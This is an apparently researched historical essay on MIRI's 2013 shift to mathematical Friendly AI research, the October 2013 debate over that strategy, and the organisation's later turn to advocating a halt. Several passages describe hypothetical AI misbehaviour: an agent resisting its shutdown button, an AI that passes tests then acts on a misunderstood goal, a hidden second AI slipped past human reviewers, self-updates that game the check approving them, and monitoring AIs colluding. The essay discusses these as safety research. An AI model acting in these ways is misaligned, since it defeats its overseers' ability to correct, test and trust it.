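In his review of the year's mathematics, Muehlhauser judged that MIRI produced about as much public Friendly AI research in 2013 as in 2000 to 2012 combined, and possibly more. The earlier work consisted of only a few non-technical papers, some philosophical writing on decision theory and three somewhat technical papers by Peter de Blanc and Daniel Dewey. Muehlhauser also thought that Yudkowsky alone had made far more progress in those earlier years than MIRI and its workshops made in 2013, but had not published most of it, so part of the achievement of 2013 was writing up old ideas properly. The comparison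 also relied on MIRI's own standard, because Muehlhauser mostly counted as Friendly AI research whatever Yudkowsky thought of as such.

In its review, MIRI acknowledged that the workshop participants were bright but almost all under 30, and that few had published much. More experienced researchers would have known more of the existing results and been better at writing for academic journals. The workshops also led to less independent work than Muehlhauser had hoped. He thought mathematicians who took up the problems simply as mathematics tended to drift towards questions of no use to MIRI, and that the people who contributed most had Friendly AI in mind throughout.

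The writing was another weakness. The most common complaint Muehlhauser heard from the leading researchers MIRI wanted to work with was that its papers were not formal enough, or not clear enough to be worth the effort. Better papers took a lot of time, about two months of researchers' time for the one on tiling agents, which is why Yudkowsky posted quick explanations on Facebook. At the end of 2013 he was the only researcher among MIRI's five full-time staff.

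### Was the probabilistic logic result oversold?

In autumn 2013, Muehlhauser argued in the LessWrong post *The Inefficiency of Theoretical Discovery* that theoretical research leaves many easy discoveries unmade. His examples included the probabilistic logic result, which used ideas from the 1940s but did not appear until 2013.

Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student working on AI and program verification, disagreed in the comments. Steinhardt found the result interesting but thought MIRI had "oversold" it, because the problem behind it might not matter in practice. People predict their own future behaviour without running into Löb's theorem, and computer scientists routinely prove facts about programs even though no method works for all programs. Steinhardt was no more impressed by the work on robust cooperation, arguing that new theorems were bound to come easily because MIRI had invented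 this form of decision theory and nobody else studied it.

Christiano, the result's main author, agreed that Muehlhauser had overstated its importance, and called his own work "plausibly but not obviously a significant contribution." But he thought Steinhardt had missed that no known formal system captures people's ability to reason that their decisions are good because their beliefs match reality. Knowing that people can do this doesn't explain how they do it. Christiano accepted that robust cooperation was a toy problem on which one should expect quick progress.

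Fallenstein replied that the obstacle is unrelated to some programs being impossible to analyse. An AI can choose a successor that is easy to analyse, but that successor will build another, and so on. Nobody can check the design of the millionth AI in advance, so the first has to rely on a general argument that safe AIs build only safe AIs. That argument depends on the step that Löb's theorem blocks. Fallenstein doubted that ordinary human judgment could make billions of such changes safely.

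This answers the point about program analysis but not Steinhardt's demand for a concrete example of a realistic AI running into the obstacle. Fallenstein could offer only simplified models, explaining that nobody could yet write down a real general AI of any kind. Fallenstein also conceded that the July workshop had stumbled because the participants did not know Haim Gaifman's earlier work on logical uncertainty well enough, which supports Muehlhauser's worry about experience.

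### What researchers still use

Of the 2013 results, robust cooperation has most clearly led to later technical work. Levine uses FairBot to introduce mathematicians to AI safety, and asks how long the proofs must be before two limited FairBots cooperate. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, wrote the theory of such limited programs in the proof checker Lean and determined the previously unknown outcome of a match between two of them. They also extended the theory to programs that know only part of each other's code. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, more transparency led to more cooperation. They consider this a danger, because AI systems meant to check each other might collude instead. Steinhardt's remark that nobody else studied this kind of problem is no longer true.

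Probabilistic logic is less prominent in this literature. Levine uses logical induction for an agent that must judge how likely an unproved statement is. This later method treats mathematical statements like shares and adjusts their prices as proofs arrive.

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) still treats Löb's theorem as a limit on self-improving AI, because the theorem stops a consistent formal system from fully proving its own reliability. The self-improving programs the paper describes rely instead on a limited working model of themselves.

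*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) cites the tiling agents paper as related work and reaches a similar limit by a different argument. It shows that no automatic check can accept every real improvement to an AI and reject everything else, because an update could run the check on itself, then behave badly if accepted and well if rejected. A check that requires a proof of improvement never accepts a bad update if its proof system is sound, but it fails to accept infinitely many good ones. Tests with a time limit can work reliably for what they measure, but the paper gives a series of updates in which the test score rises from 0 to *k* while the true score falls from 2*k* to *k*.

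Work on tiling itself continues. *Seeking Collaborators*, a call for people to join it, mentions many unpublished results and proposes tiling as a test of designs. A design is flawed if an agent built to it would choose to rewrite itself into something that no longer fits the design. Most existing decision theories fail this test. One reader of the Alignment Forum version suggested avoiding the obstacle by keeping the top level of the learning system fixed, so the AI could become powerful without ever having to approve a new version of that level.

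Demski, whose blog post recorded the main result of the July 2013 workshop, has since proved a tiling theorem with Hsia and Rapoport. The theorem assumes logical omniscience, which three of the five workshops had tried to do without. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes part of that assumption by letting the agent be slightly wrong about its own future choices. The proof does not amplify these errors, but the agent must still learn to make them vanish, and the argument does not guarantee that it will.

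## Was the turn to mathematics a good plan, and what became of it?

On 27 October 2013, five weeks before the winter post, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser defended MIRI's plan to Karnofsky, Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, who all doubted it. Amodei was then a biophysicist at Stanford and now heads the AI company Anthropic. Karnofsky had called the meeting because the three often told each other that MIRI's strategy was bad, without really knowing what MIRI was doing or why. MIRI (2014) published a 62-page edited transcript in January, after donors had used up Thiel's match.

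### Would the work matter?

Karnofsky asked whether MIRI should plan to build a Friendly AI itself or produce research for everyone, whether work on its technical problems would help with either, and whether it was attracting the right people. Yudkowsky answered that nobody else was doing the work. He had little hope of handing useful results to some AI project thirty years later, because the project would have to care about safety from the start. MIRI was therefore looking for researchers rather than people who could influence others.

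Muehlhauser had more varied reasons. He thought some things about strategy could be learned only by trying to design a safe system. He also thought technical work attracted stronger thinkers, and he still held his reasons from April.

Steinhardt thought this put too much weight on intelligence, since mathematicians might not have the most useful skills. He also disputed that AI researchers generally saw reflection, a system's reasoning about itself, as an important problem. Yudkowsky conceded that the Löbian obstacle might never arise in a real AI, or might have a simple solution that everyone had missed, which was more than one might expect from MIRI's papers. He valued the problem because it was "crisp" enough for other people to work on and offered a way into reflection. Although Steinhardt had heard him say this several times, he had always taken him to mean that the obstacle was real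 but minor.

This is a reasonable way to choose a first problem in a new field. But it means the year's best-known mathematics was less connected to safe AI than a donor might have assumed, and its value depended heavily on how later work used it.

### Does safety have to come first?

Steinhardt was not convinced that developers had to build safety in from the start. He argued that the more technical safety research people do, the later in development they can add its results. Building safety in from the start requires the least research but much more outreach to persuade developers to do it, and MIRI had just cut its outreach.

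Muehlhauser compared a safe AI to autopilot software, whose designers choose a different architecture because they need guarantees about how it will behave. He thought the easiest route to AGI was probably a huge jumble of machine learning and specialised programs, which would be hard to make safe afterwards.

Amodei asked whether it would be unsafe for a Friendly AI to include a vision system as good as a human's if Google had built it with statistical learning and nobody could follow its inner workings. Yudkowsky was "basically happy" to include it, as long as people understood the learning algorithm and the component only formed beliefs. He wanted rigour in the parts that choose actions or rewrite the system, where one error could permanently change its purpose. He argued that a system can discover its false beliefs when its predictions fail, but has no comparable way to discover that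 its values are wrong.

They disagreed more about testing. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that makes people happy by making them smile. It passes 10,000 tests, becomes far more powerful, and then fills the universe with smiling faces. Test results apply only to conditions like those of the tests, and becoming superintelligent changes the conditions. Steinhardt and Amodei found this implausible, because an AI that confused smiles with happiness would fail long before it became dangerous. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would know the difference, but its programmers would have misunderstood its goal. This answers the objection well, and Steinhardt said later in the conversation that an AI could have concepts of what people care about without acting on them.

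Karnofsky agreed that the problem was extremely hard, but he thought researchers should wait until they had advanced AI tools to experiment with, such as a program that suggests plans and leaves the decision to people. Yudkowsky feared that there would be no time left by then. He also thought people would follow plans they did not understand. For example, he said an AI might design a facility for curing malaria that contained a second, smaller AI labelled as an efficiency component. Amodei expected that tools for inspecting the first AI's reasoning would reveal the second AI. Yudkowsky conceded that if Friendly AI turned out to be much easier than he expected, it would be because such transparency was easier than he thought. Amodei called this the "linchpin" of the debate.

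Steinhardt had the better sense of where the technology was going. When Yudkowsky suggested that neural networks had "lost", Steinhardt replied that they were "the hottest thing around", and today's leading AI systems are neural networks. On transparency, Yudkowsky's prediction has held up better. He expected developers to make systems work first and interpret them second, and they largely did.

### Could other researchers take it up?

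Karnofsky thought the problem was too hard for a small team that Yudkowsky had trained himself. He thought it needed a whole academic field, like string theory, and that MIRI should spend more time with people who worked on AI. Yudkowsky doubted that academics would make progress, because people who proposed designs for Friendly AI seldom asked, as a computer security expert would, how their ideas could fail. Karnofsky expected this to change once good researchers took the subject seriously. Amodei objected that Yudkowsky's examples all came from Friendly AI, where his own judgment was the standard.

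Muehlhauser was puzzled by this part of the argument because he saw much of his daily work as engaging academics. The practical question was how to present problems to them. Yudkowsky believed that MIRI had to solve at least half of a problem before anyone else could take over. Steinhardt and Amodei thought a plain English description was enough for trained researchers, if it also explained why the problem mattered.

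They tried this out with one of Yudkowsky's problems, which was to design an agent that pursues a goal and can rewrite itself, but has no incentive to remove its own shutdown button. Steinhardt suggested a program that regularly reads an input and stops if the input is 1. Yudkowsky objected that an agent with a goal would prevent anyone from sending the 1, for instance by putting its hand over the button. After several more attempts, Steinhardt said he understood the problem but thought others had to come first. Plain English had been enough to explain the problem to a capable researcher, though it took some time. MIRI took up the problem in *Corrigibility*, one of fourteen technical papers and reports that MIRI's *2014 review* (2015) lists for that year.

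According to the summary of disagreements published with the transcript (MIRI 2014), Karnofsky and Amodei also consider it relatively easy to rally people behind a safety concern, while Yudkowsky considers it hard. Steinhardt returned to the subject in a conversation with Muehlhauser on 21 January (summarised in MIRI 2014). He thought MIRI's main difficulty with other researchers might be cultural. He would have started the argument from badly engineered software and people's growing reliance on autonomous systems. Muehlhauser had already drafted an article along those lines.

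### What MIRI's own evidence showed

MIRI had some evidence for cutting its outreach. In the outreach part of its self-review, it reported no specific sign that its talks on controlling superintelligence had been valuable, except at a summit of the effective altruism movement, whose members look for the most effective ways to do good. The audience there already knew related ideas, and some of them donated. MIRI also held two events in the Bay Area for about 65 and 75 people, most of them close friends of the organisation, and no major press stories followed. Muehlhauser acknowledged that it was early to expect results.

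Indirect outreach seemed to work better. When people first did something useful for MIRI, Muehlhauser usually asked how they had found MIRI, and the most common answer was Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel. MIRI had given away more than 2,500 paperbacks of the opening chapters. But among the larger donors MIRI surveyed later, Yudkowsky's blog posts were far ahead of the novel.

These findings support giving fewer talks about superintelligence. They support putting mathematics first less strongly, because Yudkowsky wrote the novel on a MIRI salary while he was its only full-time researcher. Each chapter took time from the mathematics, and MIRI had no common measure of the two.

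In the operations part of its self-review, MIRI admitted that it had found no numbers that measured what it cared about. Muehlhauser explained that improving payroll, databases and other administration had taken too much of the executives' time, and that he had set no deadlines for developing better measures. He was therefore relying mostly on his own impressions.

Muehlhauser still became more confident. In MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014), he wrote that MIRI had "tested and validated" its new focus and should now expand it. He pointed to the year's research progress, successful outreach by other organisations, and reports that AI researchers were starting to ask what technical problems they could work on. The reports about AI researchers are the most relevant to Karnofsky's doubts, but Muehlhauser had heard them only second-hand.

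### What happened to the four spending plans

Hiring went well. Fallenstein and Soares, who had both attended workshops in 2013, became full-time researchers in April 2014. Muehlhauser announced their hiring in a newsletter, along with that of two researchers who would do other work. Soares had qualified for a workshop by studying textbooks from a reading list on MIRI's website, and he later became MIRI's executive director. LaVictoire, who had led the work on robust cooperation, joined in March 2015, bringing the number of full-time technical researchers to four.

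MIRI largely dropped the plan for more workshops, holding only one research workshop in 2014 after the one in December 2013. Newcomers had found it hard to contribute, so MIRI invited mostly experienced people and gave its own researchers more time to write up results. For beginners, it funded independent local groups called MIRIx. By March 2015 there were 14 of these groups, and about 85 people had attended at least one of their workshops.

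The open problems did get written descriptions. Rob Bensinger and others turned Yudkowsky's Facebook explanations into LessWrong posts on naturalised induction, the problem of how a reasoner can treat itself as part of the physical world it is learning about. More importantly, MIRI published an overview of its technical agenda, *Aligning superintelligence with human interests*, and an accompanying study guide. The overview and guide were closer to what Steinhardt and Amodei had recommended, and newcomers no longer had to piece the programme together from blog posts and workshop reports.

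Results on the strategic side were mixed. *Smarter Than Us* appeared in 2014, but Stuart Armstrong had written it in late 2012 and it had only been waiting for staff time. MIRI also published 15 analyses and 54 interviews that year. In MIRI's *2013 in review strategic and expository research* (2014), Muehlhauser had called interviews highly efficient and planned at least four a month. He reached that number, but by mid-year MIRI was giving them lower priority because the returns seemed to be diminishing. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, but the guide to it was late. In March 2015 MIRI was still running the reading group whose material it meant to use for the guide.

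### The $1.7 million goal

MIRI called its $1.7 million target for March 2014 to March 2015 a "stretch" goal. The target was only slightly more than the previous year's income, but that income had included McCaleb's unusually large gift.

MIRI raised $1,237,557 in calendar year 2014. The periods differ by two months, but on these figures MIRI fell short by about $460,000, or 27 percent. McCaleb gave about $105,000 this time. Excluding his gifts, donations grew slightly from 2013 to 2014, so the shortfall does not mean that MIRI's other supporters were turning away from the new research.

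Muehlhauser explained that shortly after setting the goal, MIRI had decided to concentrate on recruiting, and he still thought this was right. But the mid-2014 plan, which he wrote after a fundraising event in May, had "fundraise heavily" among its three main aims. MIRI must have changed its priorities later than he implied, or never acted on that part of the plan.

### From a technical agenda to a campaign for a halt

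The research programme kept growing for a few years. MIRI took in about $1.3 million in 2015 and started 2016 with six full-time researchers, according to its *End-of-the-year fundraiser and grant successes* (2016). MIRI's *2015 in review* (2016) reported more progress than expected on logical uncertainty and naturalised induction, and less on error tolerance, which includes the shutdown problem.

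MIRI was again measuring itself against its own expectations. The Open Philanthropy Project, a funder that had grown out of GiveWell, made a more independent assessment. While considering a grant in 2016, it had twelve anonymous reviewers, four of them its own technical advisers, evaluate recent MIRI papers.

One of the papers continued the 2013 work on tiling agents. Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar used HOL, a system for computer-checked proofs, to implement a way for a program to trust proofs from a later version of itself. The number of updates is still finite, as in the 2013 chain of ever weaker theories, but designers can make it as large as they like. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), an outside expert called the work an important milestone and guessed that only about twenty people had the background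 to start such a project immediately. The expert noted that nobody had tried the method on an actual self-updating program.

Two of the funder's advisers doubted that the problem would matter in practice. They expected AI to reason mainly by rules of thumb, and one of them thought people would have to establish from experience how reliable it was. Steinhardt held a similar view in 2013. One adviser still found the paper about as promising as other AI safety research, and the other found it less promising.

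Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, agreed that practical AI would almost certainly not be based on logic. MIRI used logic because it offered the simplest setting for studying a reasoner that cannot work out everything that follows from what it knows. He argued that if rules of thumb approximate a method that fails when it reasons about itself, they will probably fail too. He thought the real disagreement between MIRI and the advisers was about how hard it would be to make AI safe without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and whether basic research could change which kind of advanced AI came first. Developers have since built very capable systems without such an understanding, so MIRI's research did not change the course of AI in the way he hoped. People still disagree about how safe such systems can be made.

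Open Philanthropy continued to support MIRI despite the doubts. In October 2017, it gave MIRI $1.25 million, slightly more than MIRI had raised from all donors in 2014.

That year MIRI also moved its main effort to a new research programme that involved much more engineering. In December 2020, Soares wrote that this programme had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their focus. He was not referring to the mathematics of 2013. But in a January 2024 strategy update, MIRI judged that the whole field had made little progress compared with what was needed, "including at MIRI".

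Malo Bourgon, MIRI's program manager in 2013 and now its chief executive, wrote in the update that policy and communication would probably take priority over research from then on. MIRI wanted governments to agree internationally to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood it much better. Bourgon thought such efforts were very unlikely to succeed, but still more likely to succeed than any other plan he knew of.

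This reversed much of the 2013 strategy, in which MIRI left outreach to others. One reason was that the public and policymakers had taken the danger more seriously than MIRI expected, which fits what Karnofsky and Amodei had told Yudkowsky ten years earlier. But they did so after the release of ChatGPT, when people could try a powerful AI for themselves, so their reaction does not show that a public campaign would have worked in 2013.

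In a footnote, Bourgon's colleague Lisa Thiergart disagreed with the new priorities. She thought research was still MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term, and wanted more of it to be empirical and useful to regulators. In 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares argued for a halt in a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.
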